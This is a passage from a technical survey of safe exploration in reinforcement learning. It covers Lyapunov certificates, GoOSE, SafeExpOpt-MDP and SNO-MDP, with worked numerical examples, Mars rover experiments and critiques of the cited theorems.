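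$$u(s, \pi(s)) < v(s) - L_{\Delta v}\, \tau \quad \text{with} \quad L_{\Delta v} = L_v L_f (L_\pi + 1) + L_v$$

where $L_f$ and $L_\pi$ are Lipschitz constants of the dynamics and the policy. If this holds, then with probability at least $1 - \delta$ the Lyapunov function decreases everywhere in $V(c)$, between the grid points too.

The margin bounds how much the change in value over one step can differ between a grid point and the states near it. At a state within $\tau$ of the grid point, the policy's action differs by at most $L_\pi \tau$, so the next state differs by at most $L_f(1 + L_\pi)\tau$ and its value by at most $L_v L_f (1 + L_\pi)\tau$. The value of the present state differs by at most $L_v \tau$. These two bounds on value add up to $L_{\Delta v}\tau$, so if the value decreases by more than that at the grid point, it also decreases at every state within $\tau$. A state at the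 edge of the level set may have its nearest grid point just outside the set, so a careful implementation should check those points as well.

For example, let $L_v = 1$, $L_f = 1$, $L_\pi = 0.5$ and $\tau = 0.01$. Then $L_{\Delta v} = 1.5 + 1 = 2.5$ and the margin is 0.025. At a grid state with $v(s) = 0.40$, the upper bound has to be below 0.375. Suppose the predicted next value is 0.30. If the error bound $L_v \beta \sigma$ is 0.05, the upper bound is 0.35 and the state passes. If the error bound is 0.08, the upper bound is 0.38 and the state fails. We can still be confident that the value falls at the grid point itself, from 0.40 to at most 0.38, but not that it falls at all the states around it.

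More measurements reduce the error bound, and a finer grid reduces the margin. Either change could make the failing state pass here. For example, a finer grid with $\tau = 0.005$ would give a threshold of 0.3875.

The check needs no grid over actions. It uses only the action that the policy would take at each grid state, and $L_\pi$ bounds how much that action can change between grid states. The policy must therefore be smooth. If $L_\pi$ were 10 instead of 0.5, $L_{\Delta v}$ would rise from 2.5 to 12, and keeping the same margin would take a grid 4.8 times finer in each direction, or about 23 times as many points for a system with two state variables. This matters for neural networks, because the usual bound on a network's Lipschitz constant multiplies bounds for its layers and tends to be far too high.

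### The area around the goal

The condition always fails close to the goal, however much data the agent has. Since $v$ is never negative, the upper bound on the next value can't be either, so the condition fails at every grid state with $v(s) \leq L_{\Delta v}\tau$. In the example, these are the states with a value of at most 0.025. With $v(s) = s^2$ on the interval from −0.5 to 0.5, where $L_v$ is 1, that covers all states within 0.16 of the goal, almost a third of the way to the edge. If the agent uses a local constant, based on the slope at each state instead of the steepest slope anywhere, the failing region shrinks to roughly 0.05 on either side, because $s^2$ is nearly flat around zero.

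In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues handled this with an explicit assumption that the system converges to the goal from every state in a small starting set $S_0$. They defined the certified region as the union of $S_0$ and the largest level set that passes. In 2017, they instead set the initial upper bound to $v(s) - L_{\Delta v}\tau$ for every state-action pair in the starting set, so these pairs pass automatically. Near the goal this value is negative, so it can't be a true bound on $v$. It is better understood as marking the starting set as trusted.

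The accompanying code, *safe learning* (Berkenkamp, Turchetta and colleagues, 2017), lets the user specify grid points that count as safe from the beginning. One of its automated tests uses grid points at −1, 0 and 1, with $v(s) = s^2$ and a policy that brings the state 10 per cent closer to zero at each step. The initial safe set contains only the middle point. With a grid constant of 0.5, the algorithm should certify no other points, because the value at the outer points falls only from 1 to 0.81. With a constant of zero, all three points should count as safe. Even then, the goal has to be in the initial safe set, because its value is already zero and can't fall any further.

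This leaves a small gap. The starting set is trusted because of the initial policy, but each update may also change what the policy does near the goal. This problem did not arise in 2016 because the policy was fixed. Once the policy changes, the grid check shows only that the system keeps approaching the goal until it enters the unchecked area. The system might then stay there without settling, which is hardly a safety problem for a pendulum within a fraction of a degree of upright. An implementation should also use the same upper bounds to confirm that no single step from the unchecked area could leave $V(c)$.

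### Updating the policy without losing the certificate

In the idealised algorithm, the agent chooses the policy and the level $c$ together. It searches all policies with Lipschitz constant $L_\pi$ for the one that allows the largest $c$ such that every grid state in $V(c)$ passes the test. It follows directly (Theorem 3) that, with probability at least $1 - \delta$, the certified set lies inside the true region of attraction of the current policy after every update.

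The certified set has to be a complete level set, so it can exclude states that pass the check. If one grid state with a value of 0.3 fails, $c$ has to stay below 0.3, even if all the states on the other side of the goal pass up to a value of 0.9. The shape of $v$ therefore limits how much the agent can certify. *The Lyapunov Neural Network* (Richards, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2018) addresses this by learning $v$ as a neural network whose level sets adapt to the safe region. *Off Policy Lyapunov Stability in Reinforcement Learning* (Gill and Constantiescu, 2025) learns a Lyapunov function alongside the policy from data that other policies may have collected, to reduce the number of samples needed.

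Berkenkamp and colleagues describe the joint search for a policy and a level as intractable. It also ignores performance, since a policy with a large region of attraction may take a slow or costly route to the goal. Their practical version therefore updates the policy first and computes the level afterwards. Let $k(s, a) \geq 0$ be the cost of a step, which is zero only at the goal, and $J(s)$ the discounted total cost from state $s$ under the learned model's mean predictions. Gradient descent adjusts the policy to reduce the following quantity, integrated over the state space:

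$$k(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma J(\mu(s, \pi(s))) + \lambda \left( u(s, \pi(s)) - v(s) + L_{\Delta v}\tau \right)$$

The first two terms are the long-run cost. The last term is positive where the state fails the test of Theorem 2, and they set its weight, $\lambda$, to 1. Because $L_{\Delta v}$ contains the policy's Lipschitz constant, the last term also favours smoother policies.

This is a penalty, so gradient descent can still produce a policy that fails the test in many states. Safety doesn't depend on the penalty, because the agent recomputes the largest level that passes the test for the new policy and collects data only within that level set. If the region has shrunk, the agent can go back to the previous policy, whose certificate is still valid.

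### Choosing experiments the backup policy can undo

A fixed policy always takes the same action in a given state, so the agent has to deviate from it to learn what other actions do. The algorithm determines which deviations are safe.

1. Update the policy by gradient descent.
2. Find the largest $c$ for which every grid state in $V(c)$ passes the test of Theorem 2.
3. Form the sampling set: all pairs of a state $s$ in $V(c)$ and an action $a$ from a finite set for which $u(s, a) \leq c$.
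4. Pick the pair in this set with the widest interval between $l(s, a)$ and $u(s, a)$, steer the system to that state and take that action.
5. Add the observed next state to the Gaussian process.

An experimental action only has to keep the system inside the certified region, even if $v$ increases, because the current policy can bring the system back from anywhere in that region. Suppose $c$ is 0.5 and the agent is in a state with $v(s) = 0.40$. An action with an upper bound of 0.45 is a permissible experiment, although it fails the test of Theorem 2 because it could take the system further from the goal. An action with an upper bound of 0.55 is not permissible, because it could take the system outside the region.

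The current policy thus serves as the backup policy. The agent may explore however it likes, as long as it switches to the backup whenever the next experimental action could take it beyond $V(c)$. Unlike the backup policies of 2008, this one comes with a proof, and the region it covers grows as the agent learns. SafeMDP searched for a path back to the earlier safe set, but here the decrease of $v$ shows that a way back exists, so the agent doesn't have to plan one.

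In step 4, Berkenkamp and colleagues assume that the agent can steer the system to any state in the certified region, which a motor with limited torque may be unable to do. They acknowledge that unreachable parts of the state space limit every exploration scheme. In 2016, Berkenkamp and colleagues suggested choosing measurements only from states that the system can reach safely, but they assumed that this set was given.

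Actions are discretised only in the sampling set in step 3 and in the mathematical analysis of exploration. The analysis measures exploration by the number of pairs of a grid state and an action from the finite set about which the agent can learn safely. This number must be finite for the proof to work. Berkenkamp and colleagues add that "despite this discretization, the policy takes values on the continuous domain". The sampling set doesn't need a complete list of pairs, since they say that random sampling or a global optimisation method can find suitable ones. They also recommend keeping experimental actions close to those the policy would choose, because gradient descent changes the policy only a little at a time and data about very different actions would rarely help to enlarge the region.

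### What Theorem 4 guarantees about exploration

Berkenkamp and colleagues prove their exploration result for a more cautious algorithm. Like SafeMDP, it intersects confidence intervals and extends safety through Lipschitz constants, but it does so for state-action pairs. They compare it with an ideal explorer that starts from the same pairs $S_0$, is given $v(f(s, a))$ to within $\epsilon$ on the safe set and always finds the best policy. Let $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$ be the set of pairs that this explorer can certify, and $S_n$ the algorithm's sampling set after $n$ measurements.

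Theorem 4 assumes that the norm of the error $e$ is at most $B$ and that the agent always measures the most uncertain safe pair. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, the certified region then always lies inside the true region of attraction, and no experiment takes the system out of it. After finitely many measurements,

$$\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0) \subseteq S_n \subseteq \bar{R}_0(S_0)$$

This is complete exploration in the same sense as for SafeMDP, but relative to the given $v$ and the permitted policies. A better Lyapunov function might certify a much larger region.

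The sufficient number of measurements satisfies

$$\frac{n}{\beta_n^2\, \Gamma_n} \geq \frac{8\, q\, L_v^2 \left( |\bar{R}_0(S_0)| + 1 \right)}{\epsilon^2 \ln(1 + \nu^{-2})}$$

where $q$ is the number of state variables and $|\bar{R}_0(S_0)|$ the number of pairs that perfect knowledge could certify. In the statement of the theorem, $L_v^2$ stands in the denominator, but two of the corollaries behind it have it in the numerator, and that must be right. A steeper $v$ turns the same uncertainty about the next state into a wider interval for its value, so the agent needs more data, not less.

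For two state variables, $L_v = 1$, 1,000 pairs, and noise and accuracy both equal to 0.1, the bound is about $10^8$ measurements if the capacity stays at 20, the norm bound is 2 and $\delta$ is 0.05. The bound for SafeMDP under similar conditions is $10^{15}$, and the difference is mostly because the 2017 paper uses a tighter formula for $\beta$. Even $10^8$ measurements is far more than any machine would carry out, and 1,000 pairs is very few for a continuous problem.

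### The value function as a Lyapunov candidate

The theorems take $v$ as given, but the experiment needs a concrete one. Berkenkamp and colleagues use the long-run cost $J$, which they compute anyway to improve the policy. Without discounting, the Bellman equation for costs is

$$v(s) = k(s, \pi(s)) + v(f(s, \pi(s)))$$

Every step from a state other than the goal has a positive cost. If the total cost is finite, the remaining cost must therefore fall after each such step, so $v(f(s, \pi(s))) < v(s)$, which is the decrease condition. Berkenkamp and colleagues print the inequality the wrong way round in their paper, as $v(s) \leq v(f(s, \pi(s)))$, which would mean that the value never falls. This is evidently a slip, since the surrounding argument only makes sense with the other sign. Berkenkamp repeats the claim in his thesis in terms of negative rewards and leaves out the inequality.

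Discounting causes a more serious problem. With a discount factor $\gamma$ below 1, the equation becomes $v(s) = k(s, \pi(s)) + \gamma\, v(f(s, \pi(s)))$, and solving for the next value gives

$$v(f(s, \pi(s))) = \frac{v(s) - k(s, \pi(s))}{\gamma}$$

This is smaller than $v(s)$ only if

$$k(s, \pi(s)) > (1 - \gamma)\, v(s)$$

A positive cost no longer guarantees that the value falls. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $v(s) = 10$, a step with a cost of 0.5 raises the value to $9.5 / 0.9 \approx 10.6$. For the value to fall, the cost would have to exceed 1, or 0.1 with $\gamma = 0.99$.

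A discounted value function can be finite, zero at the goal and positive everywhere else even if the system is unstable. Suppose the state $s$ grows by 5 per cent at every step and each step has cost $s^2$. The system then moves away from the goal unless it starts there. But with $\gamma = 0.9$, the discounted total cost is about $129 s^2$, because the discount shrinks future costs slightly faster than the growing state increases them.

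This doesn't invalidate the safety check, because the algorithm treats the value function only as a candidate Lyapunov function and tests whether it decreases at every grid state. For the runaway system, with valid confidence intervals, the test would fail everywhere outside the trusted starting set, so the agent would certify no new states. A discount factor that is too low therefore makes the method certify fewer states, or none, but doesn't produce a false certificate. The other properties of a Lyapunov function need checking too. Berkenkamp and colleagues use a piecewise linear approximation of the value function over a triangulated state space, which lets them verify with a graph search that its level sets have the required shape.

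The method uses value functions to guide the policy update and to supply the shape of the safe region. Neither use requires a finite set of actions. The policy update uses gradient descent instead of comparing all possible actions. The theorems don't require $v$ to be a value function, and the 2016 pendulum example used a quadratic function from a standard linear controller.

### The pendulum experiment

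The experiment balances a simulated pendulum whose state is its angle and angular velocity. The action is a continuous torque, limited so that the pendulum inevitably falls once it leans too far. The prior model is again a linear approximation with too small a mass and no friction. The best policy for this model pushes too weakly for the real pendulum and keeps it upright only from a small set of states, which serves as the starting set.

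The policy is a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units each. After 50 data points, the certified region had grown well beyond the starting set and still lay inside the true region of attraction, which Berkenkamp and colleagues could compute because they had written the simulator. The pendulum never fell during learning, and the new policy brought it upright much more effectively than the initial one.

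Fifty measurements are very few for training a neural network on a physical task. They were enough because the policy learns from the model's predictions over the whole state space, and the measurements from the real system only have to correct those predictions.

The practical version gives up the exploration guarantee of Theorem 4. Gradient descent may find a policy whose certified region is smaller than the largest possible one, and the agent may stop expanding the region too early. Berkenkamp and colleagues say that the safety guarantee remains, which is true of the algorithm as written if $\beta$ is large enough for all confidence intervals to hold at once. The experiment's fixed multiplier of 2 does not ensure this. In the worked example, a state passed with an error bound of 0.05. If that bound came from a multiplier of 2, the multiplier of 3.96 from the earlier calculation would raise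 it to about 0.099 and the upper bound to 0.399, so the state would fail. The experiment also uses local Lipschitz constants for $v$, which is legitimate as long as each constant is valid for the states to which the algorithm applies it.

The experiment therefore shows that the method can work on one simulated system with two state variables, using a less cautious setting than its proof requires. It can't show how often the pendulum would fall under that setting, because one learning run could succeed even if the failure rate were fairly high.

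### Why the grid limits the number of state variables

The test of Theorem 2 has to check every grid state in the candidate region. Because $\tau$ limits the sum of the differences over all variables, the grid spacing for each variable has to shrink as variables are added. For a fixed $\tau$, the number of grid points therefore grows faster than exponentially with the number of variables.

| State variables | Grid points |
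|---|---|
| 1 | 100 |
| 2 | 40,000 |
| 3 | 27 million |
| 4 | 26 billion |
| 6 | 47 quadrillion |

A pendulum needs only two variables, but a rigid flying vehicle needs twelve, for its position, its orientation and the rates at which both change. A coarser grid doesn't solve the problem, because the margin grows in proportion to $\tau$ and soon exceeds any decrease the policy could achieve. The Gaussian process is also an obstacle, because problems with many dimensions usually require more data and, as Moerland and colleagues note, models of this kind need more computation as the data set grows.

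Some of the computation can be done while the system runs under its old policy, because every policy that the algorithm returns is safe within its certified region for any number of steps. Berkenkamp and colleagues also suggest an adaptive grid, with points close together only where the decrease is small, and *safe learning* includes an example for the pendulum. This saves many points, but the grid still has to cover a region whose volume grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The number of action variables hardly affects the size of the grid, since the test uses only one action per state, however many motors that action controls.

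## 2018 to 2020: collecting reward inside the certified safe set

On a finite map with known moves, an agent can certify states as safe without a Lyapunov function. Turchetta and colleagues did this in 2016 with SafeMDP, but their rover ignores reward and always heads for the most uncertain expander. A rover that should also collect reward has to decide at each step whether to learn more about safety, learn more about reward, or go where it already expects high reward.

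### SafeExpOpt-MDP: blending two plans

Human operators make most decisions about where NASA's Mars rovers drive. At the end of each Martian day, a rover sends panorama images to Earth, where operators identify hazards and scientific targets and plan the next drive, typically of less than 100 metres. *Safe Exploration and Optimization of Constrained MDPs Using Gaussian Processes* (Wachi, Sui and colleagues, 2018) proposes SafeExpOpt-MDP, an algorithm that would let the rover make these decisions itself.

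The agent knows the deterministic transitions and uses two Gaussian processes, one for the safety function and one for the reward. It sorts the states into safe, unsafe and uncertain ones. A state counts as safe only if it also passes SafeMDP's tests for reaching it and returning from it. The agent then solves two planning problems. The pessimistic one treats uncertain states as unsafe and gives each state $s$ a value $J^-(s)$, while the optimistic one treats them as safe and gives a value $J^+(s)$. The agent moves to the neighbouring safe state with the highest blend of the two,

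$$\eta J^+(s) + (1 - \eta) J^-(s)$$

where the weight $\eta$ lies between 0 and 1.

For example, the square on the left might have a value of 5 in both problems, while the square on the right has a pessimistic value of 4 and an optimistic value of 8, because it lies on the way to promising ground that may not be safe. With $\eta = 0.5$, the blended values are 5 on the left and 6 on the right, so the agent goes right and may learn whether that ground is safe. With $\eta = 0.2$, the blended value on the right is 4.8, so the agent goes left. It could stay there permanently, since measurements on the left may never show whether the ground on the right is safe.

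The theorem doesn't rule this out. It guarantees that, for all but a limited number of steps, the blended value the agent computes is close to the same blend of the best optimistic and best pessimistic values. But the agent is meant to achieve the best value in the real problem, which lies somewhere between those two. Wachi and colleagues call their theorem an asymptotic consistency result and leave finite-time rates to future work.

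They tested the algorithm on 100 random 30-by-30 grids. It collected 0.774 of the reward available to an agent that knew everything in advance, compared with 0.740 for the method of Moldovan and Abbeel and 0.701 for SafeMDP. The spread across grids was about 0.2 for each method. If that figure is a standard deviation, the lead over Moldovan and Abbeel is only slightly larger than its standard error.

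The gaps were wider in two Mars simulations, where the rover earned a reward of 1 for each step inside a region of scientific interest and nothing elsewhere. The first simulation covered a 40 by 30 metre patch, and the second covered a 1.75 by 1.75 kilometre area around Holden Crater.

| Method | Reward, small patch | Reward, Holden Crater |
|---|---|---|
| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 36 | 67 |
| Moldovan and Abbeel | 29 | 45 |
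| SafeMDP | 5 | 0 |
| Safety known in advance | 48 | 78 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 63 | 458 |

Knowing the safety function in advance would have raised the reward at Holden Crater only from 67 to 78. The rover lost far more reward because it had no information about where the region of interest was. Until it came across the region, it rated all directions equally and chose among them at random.

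### GoOSE: learning about safety only where it matters

*Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) criticises both earlier approaches. SafeMDP learns about the whole boundary of the safe set, most of which may be irrelevant to the task. SafeExpOpt-MDP doesn't actively learn about the constraint and can't guarantee finding a safe path to a goal if one exists. The paper proposes GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration), an add-on for algorithms that ignore safety.

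The existing algorithm, called the oracle, proposes a decision, such as a state to visit, from the optimistic safe set, which contains everything that could still turn out to be safe. If the proposal is also in the pessimistic safe set, the agent carries it out. If not, GoOSE looks for certified states where a measurement could help certify the proposal or states on the way to it, and the agent measures the most uncertain of these. GoOSE repeats this until it either certifies the proposal or rules it out. If it rules the proposal out, the oracle proposes another decision.

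A priority function determines which uncertain states GoOSE tries to certify first. For a rover with a fixed destination, it can favour states on the shortest path that might be safe. If the function gives every state the same priority, GoOSE chooses its measurements as SafeMDP does. *Transductive Active Learning* (2024) describes GoOSE as a remedy for the "undirected" expansion of SafeOpt.

GoOSE also certifies states in fewer rounds from the same data. In the earlier example of five states on a line, SafeMDP needed another round to admit state four, although one measurement had already certified both three and four. GoOSE repeats the certification and the path tests until nothing changes, so it admits both states at once. On a chain of $m$ states where each lower bound certifies the next state, this takes one round instead of $m - 1$.

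Like SafeMDP, GoOSE stays safe with probability at least $1 - \delta$ and has a finite bound on the number of safety measurements, whatever the priority function. The oracle decisions that the agent carries out are the same as if the oracle had started with the right safe set, so GoOSE preserves the oracle's guarantees over that set. But the theorem doesn't account for the reward a rover loses while driving around to take safety measurements.

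Turchetta and colleagues tested this on 64 routes across 16 maps of Mars, with squares 10 metres wide. GoOSE needed 30.0 per cent as many measurements as SafeMDP to find a first safe path, and SafeExpOpt-MDP needed 38.4 per cent. SafeExpOpt-MDP's exploration cost was 0.7 per cent of SafeMDP's, compared with 12.7 per cent for GoOSE. But SafeExpOpt-MDP took about five times as long as SafeMDP to compute each step because it had to solve two planning problems, while GoOSE took 37.8 per cent as long as SafeMDP.

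Before each run, they also fitted the Gaussian process to 1,000 noisy measurements from random places on the map. In a real mission, these measurements could come from satellite images. This partly explains how an operator would tune the method for ground that no rover has visited.

### SNO-MDP: safety first, then reward

With GoOSE, the rover was given a destination. In Wachi and Sui's problem, the agent does not know which destination is best, because it also has to learn the reward function. States and actions are finite, and every state has a positive reward of at most $R_{\max}$. Their algorithm, SNO-MDP, does not learn a dynamics model, because it takes the deterministic transition function as an input.

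SNO-MDP has two steps, an idea Wachi and Sui took from a 2018 algorithm for problems without movement. It computes the pessimistic safe set $X^-$ in the same way as SafeMDP, and the optimistic safe set $X^+$ with upper confidence bounds instead of lower ones.

In step one, the agent expands $X^-$ as SafeMDP would, but measures reward as well as safety. Without early stopping, the expansion continues until SafeMDP's stopping rule applies.

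In step two, the agent stops expanding $X^-$ and collects reward inside it. For each state, it takes the upper bound on the reward, $r_u(s) = \mu_r(s) + \alpha\sigma_r(s)$, where $\mu_r$ and $\sigma_r$ are the prediction and uncertainty of the reward model and $\alpha$ is a confidence multiplier. It then solves

$$J(s) = \max_{s'} \left[ r_u(s') + \gamma J(s') \right]$$

where $s'$ ranges over the states in $X^-$ that are one move from $s$. This is a Bellman equation with the reward counted on arrival. With a handful of possible moves, the agent can solve it by repeated updates, a method called value iteration. The agent takes the best move, measures the reward where it arrives, and solves the equation again.

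The upper bound encourages the agent to try certified states whose reward it hasn't measured. Suppose it stands on a square with a known reward of 0.6, next to a certified square with a predicted reward of 0.4 and an uncertainty of 0.15. With a multiplier of 3, the neighbour's upper bound is 0.85, so the agent goes there. If the reward turns out to be 0.4, the upper bound falls below 0.6 and the agent goes back. The agent collects less reward on that visit but remains safe, because both squares are in $X^-$. Wachi and Sui separate the two steps because, once the safe region is fixed, the agent can plan for reward without considering uncertainty about safety.

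### Stopping early when new ground can't pay

Step one can take very long, and much of the ground it certifies may be worthless. Wachi and Sui therefore add a test called ES² (Early Stopping of Exploration of Safety). After each round, the agent solves an auxiliary problem on the whole optimistic safe set, with the reward

$$r'(s) = \begin{cases} \mu_r(s) - \alpha\sigma_r(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is in } X^- \\ \mu_r(s) + \alpha\sigma_r(s) & \text{if } s \text{ is in } X^+ \text{ but not in } X^- \end{cases}$$

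The auxiliary problem uses the lower reward bound for certified states and the upper bound for uncertain ones, and it treats every uncertain state as safe. If its best policy still never leads from a certified state to an uncertain one, the agent ends step one.

Suppose the discount factor is 0.9 and the agent can stay on a certified square with a lower reward bound of 0.6. Staying is worth at least $0.6 / (1 - 0.9) = 6$. If an uncertain neighbouring square gives at most 0.5 per step, moving there and staying is worth at most 5, so the agent can stop exploring. If the neighbour could give up to 0.9 per step, moving there could be worth 9, so the agent keeps exploring.

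Distance also affects whether the agent stops. If $k$ uncertain squares that give at most 0.2 each lie between the agent and the square with a possible 0.9, going there is worth up to $2 + 7 \times 0.9^k$. That is about 6.1 for five squares and 5.7 for six, so the agent would stop with six or more in between.

However, the test has to hold from every certified state. At the edge of the certified set, ten moves from the 0.6 square across squares worth 0.1 each, going back is worth only about 2.9. An uncertain neighbour there that could give up to 0.5 per step could be worth 5, so exploration would continue.

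ES² doesn't affect safety, because the agent visits only certified states in either step. But as Wachi and Sui write the algorithm, ES² can make the agent overlook reward inside the certified set. After an early stop, the agent plans only over the states that the auxiliary policy leads to from some certified state, and that policy was computed using lower bounds on the rewards of certified states.

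In a two-square example, A and B are both certified, the agent can move between them, and no uncertain states remain. A has a known reward of about 0.6. The agent has never visited B, where its bounds on the reward are 0.1 and 1.0 and the true reward is 0.9. The auxiliary policy leads to A from both squares, so the agent stays on A and collects a value of about 6 instead of 9. The version without early stopping plans over all certified states and would send the agent to B, because B's upper bound is 1.0.

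### P-ES²: allowing for the chance that a state is unsafe

Treating every uncertain state as safe makes ES² slow to stop. A practical variant, P-ES², estimates the probability $p(s)$ that $g(s) \geq h$ from the Gaussian process and adds an imaginary dead end with no reward. In the auxiliary problem, a move to $s'$ succeeds with probability $p(s')$ and otherwise leads to the dead end, so the equation becomes

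$$V(s) = \max_{s'}\ p(s') \left[ r'(s') + \gamma V(s') \right]$$

This changes the earlier example. Suppose the uncertain neighbour could give 0.9 per step and is safe with a probability of 0.9, while the certified square is safe for practical purposes. The equation applies the neighbour's probability again for every step that the agent stays there, so the neighbour's value is $0.81 / (1 - 0.81) \approx 4.3$. This is less than the certified square's value of 6, so the agent stops exploring. It would continue only if the neighbour were more than about 95 per cent likely to be safe. Applying the probability only once would reduce the neighbour's value from 9 to 8.1, which is still better than 6.

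This repeated penalty is hard to justify probabilistically, because a square that was safe on the first step is still safe on the second. It makes the agent give up on squares that might well be both safe and more rewarding, so P-ES² has no guarantee of near-optimal reward. The safety guarantee still holds because the agent uses $X^-$ to decide where it may go.

### What the theorems promise

Wachi and Sui prove three theorems. The first gives the same guarantee of safe and complete exploration as SafeMDP's theorem, and again assumes a safe seed and a safety function with a bounded norm and a Lipschitz constant. But its bound counts actions instead of measurements, and requires

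$$\frac{t}{\beta_t^2\, \Gamma_t} \geq \frac{8\, |\bar{R}_0(S_0)|\, D}{\epsilon^2 \ln(1 + \nu^{-2})} \quad \text{with} \quad \beta_t = B + \nu\sqrt{2\left(\Gamma_t + 1 + \ln(1/\delta)\right)}$$

where $D$ is the diameter, the number of moves between the two states that are furthest apart. It should be the diameter of the safe region. If the map contained a crater that the rover couldn't leave, the diameter of the whole map would be infinite and no number of actions would be enough.

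Their paper treats the formula for $\beta_t$ as the square of the multiplier, and so takes its square root. This is evidently a slip, because GoOSE's theorem cites the same earlier result without the square root. The difference affects safety. With $B = 2$, noise of 0.1, a capacity of 20 and $\delta = 0.05$, the multiplier should be about 2.7, but taking the square root would reduce it to 1.6 and make the confidence intervals too narrow.

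With the larger multiplier and an accuracy of 0.1, the bound for a completely safe 32-by-32 grid is about 1.6 billion actions, so, like SafeMDP's bound, it is no use for planning a mission.

Theorem 2 concerns reward and assumes that the reward function also has a bounded norm. For all but a limited number of steps, with high probability, the value of the agent's policy is within $\epsilon_V$ of the best value, where

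$$\epsilon_V = \frac{R_{\max}\, \delta + \Sigma}{1 - \gamma}$$

and $\Sigma$ is a bound on the remaining uncertainty about the reward, which shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{t}$. "Best" here means the best policy within $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$, the states that an explorer with accuracy $\epsilon$ could certify. If the richest site on the map lies on a safe plateau surrounded by cliffs, the theorem ignores it.

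The proof compares the agent's optimistic plan with the best policy. Once the certified set contains $\bar{R}_\epsilon(S_0)$, the agent can make every move the best policy can, and its reward estimates are at least as high as the true rewards. The value it computes is therefore at least the best policy's value. Its actual value can fall short of the computed one because it overestimated the reward, by up to $\Sigma$ per step, or because the safety certificates were wrong, which has a probability of at most $\delta$.

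Theorem 3 is the same claim for ES², but with the number of actions before the early stop instead of the full exploration time. Stopping early leaves less data, so the guarantee is weaker. Suppose the maximum reward is 1, the discount factor is 0.9, and the reward model has the same noise, capacity and norm bound as above. The best conceivable value is then 10, and the guaranteed gap is as follows.

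| Actions before stopping | Guaranteed gap to the best value |
|---|---|
| 100 | 8.4 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 |
| 10,000 | 1.3 |

The gap can't fall below 0.5 in this example, because of the 5 per cent chance that the certificates are wrong.

The case of squares A and B also shows a gap in the proof of Theorem 3. One step assumes that the truly best next state is always among those the auxiliary policy would choose, but here the best next state is B, which the policy would not choose. The term $\Sigma$ doesn't cover the loss either, since it shrinks as the total number of actions grows, even if the agent never visits B. Theorem 2 doesn't need this assumption, because in its setting the agent plans over the whole certified set.

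### The synthetic grid and the Mars grid

Wachi and Sui first tested SNO-MDP on a 20 by 20 grid with random but smooth safety and reward functions. The agent could stay or move in four directions, and it observed the safety and reward of neighbouring squares as well as its own, which makes safe exploration easier. After the switch to step two, SNO-MDP reached the same average reward as an agent given both functions in advance. SafeExpOpt-MDP sometimes converged to a local optimum because it had not expanded the safe region far enough. P-ES² reached a high reward sooner than ES².

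The Mars simulation used real terrain heights on a grid of 40 by 30 squares, with the same five actions. A state was unsafe if its slope was steeper than 25 degrees. The reward was again a random smooth function. The table gives the total reward over the episode, relative to an agent with full knowledge.

| Method | Reward | Unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| SNO-MDP with P-ES² | 0.81 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP with ES² | 0.78 | 0 |
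| SafeExpOpt-MDP | 0.59 | 0 |
| SNO-MDP without early stopping | 0.49 | 0 |
| SafeMDP | 0.34 | 0 |
| Safety and reward known in advance | 1.00 | 0 |

Early stopping made the largest difference. Without it, SNO-MDP did worse than SafeExpOpt-MDP, even though only SNO-MDP has a proof of near-optimal reward. The proof applies after exploration ends, but the figures in the table also include the reward lost during exploration.

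A rough calculation suggests that the ranking depends on the length of the episode. Suppose SNO-MDP earns reward at SafeMDP's rate during step one and at the best possible rate afterwards. Its total of 0.49 without early stopping then implies that it explored for about 77 per cent of the episode, compared with 33 per cent with ES² and 29 per cent with P-ES². In an episode twice as long, SNO-MDP without early stopping would reach about 0.75 and probably overtake SafeExpOpt-MDP.

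No method took an unsafe action, so none earned extra reward by taking visible risks, and the comparison of rewards is fair in that respect. The zeros in the table are only weak evidence about safety itself, because all the learning methods rely on essentially the same pessimistic safe set and so repeatedly test one safety mechanism. The comparison also included no method without that mechanism, so it doesn't show how dangerous the terrain was. In the SafeMDP experiments of 2016, by contrast, the rover attempted unsafe moves when it ignored the threshold or moved at random.

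The settings were also less strict than the theorems require. Wachi and Sui fixed $\beta_t^2$ at 2, which under their definition makes the confidence interval extend about 1.4 standard deviations either side of the mean. A state whose lower bound is at the threshold then has about an 8 per cent chance of being unsafe, if the Gaussian process is right. Their settings for the terrain model were very close to those that Turchetta and colleagues had tuned in 2016 for a similar patch of Mars. Zero violations on one small map, with a terrain model that already suited it, do not rule out a substantial failure rate elsewhere.

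Larger maps also cause computational problems. ES² solves a planning problem over the optimistic safe set in every round, and the computation an ordinary Gaussian process needs grows with the cube of the number of measurements, so ten times the data takes about a thousand times the computation. *Computationally efficient safe exploration in reinforcement learning* (2026) identifies this cubic growth as a drawback of SNO-MDP and proposes a simpler, constant-time estimator.

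In *Safe Policy Optimization with Local Generalized Linear Function Approximations*, Wachi, Wei and Sui (2021) have the agent learn how nearby features that its sensors detect relate to safety and reward, instead of inferring safety from distance on the map. A rover that has learned what a dangerous slope looks like could then recognise one far from all its earlier measurements.

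## 2019 to 2025: finite domains with unknown or random transitions

Like SafeMDP, SNO-MDP assumes that the outcome of each rover move is known exactly. This is a strong assumption because operators may not know how the wheels behave on a new kind of soil, and the same command may have different results on different attempts.

If transitions are unknown but deterministic, a single trial shows what an action does in a given state, and a path that worked once will work again. If they are random, a state can be unsafe to enter even if a path back exists. Suppose a rover needs ten moves along a ridge to get home, and each has a 5 per cent chance of sending it over the edge. The rover gets home with a probability of only $0.95^{10} \approx 0.60$. Every possible outcome of a move must therefore leave it a safe way back. A slip that leaves the rover where it was does little harm, because it can try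 again.

Randomness also makes it harder to learn from trials. If a move goes wrong once in a thousand times, there is a 90 per cent chance that a hundred trials will all succeed. The Gaussian processes used in the earlier methods do not solve this problem, because they describe uncertainty about one fixed outcome, not the chance that a move will go wrong.

### Unknown but deterministic transitions

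The algorithm in *Efficient and Safe Exploration in Deterministic Markov Decision Processes* starts without a transition function or a safety function. It counts a state as safe if the agent can be certain of getting from there back to the safe seed. To predict untried actions, it uses two Lipschitz constants, $L_s$ for states and $L_a$ for actions. If action $a'$ once took the agent from $s'$ to $s''$, then the outcome of action $a$ in state $s$ lies within a distance

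$$L_s\, d(s, s') + L_a\, d(a, a')$$

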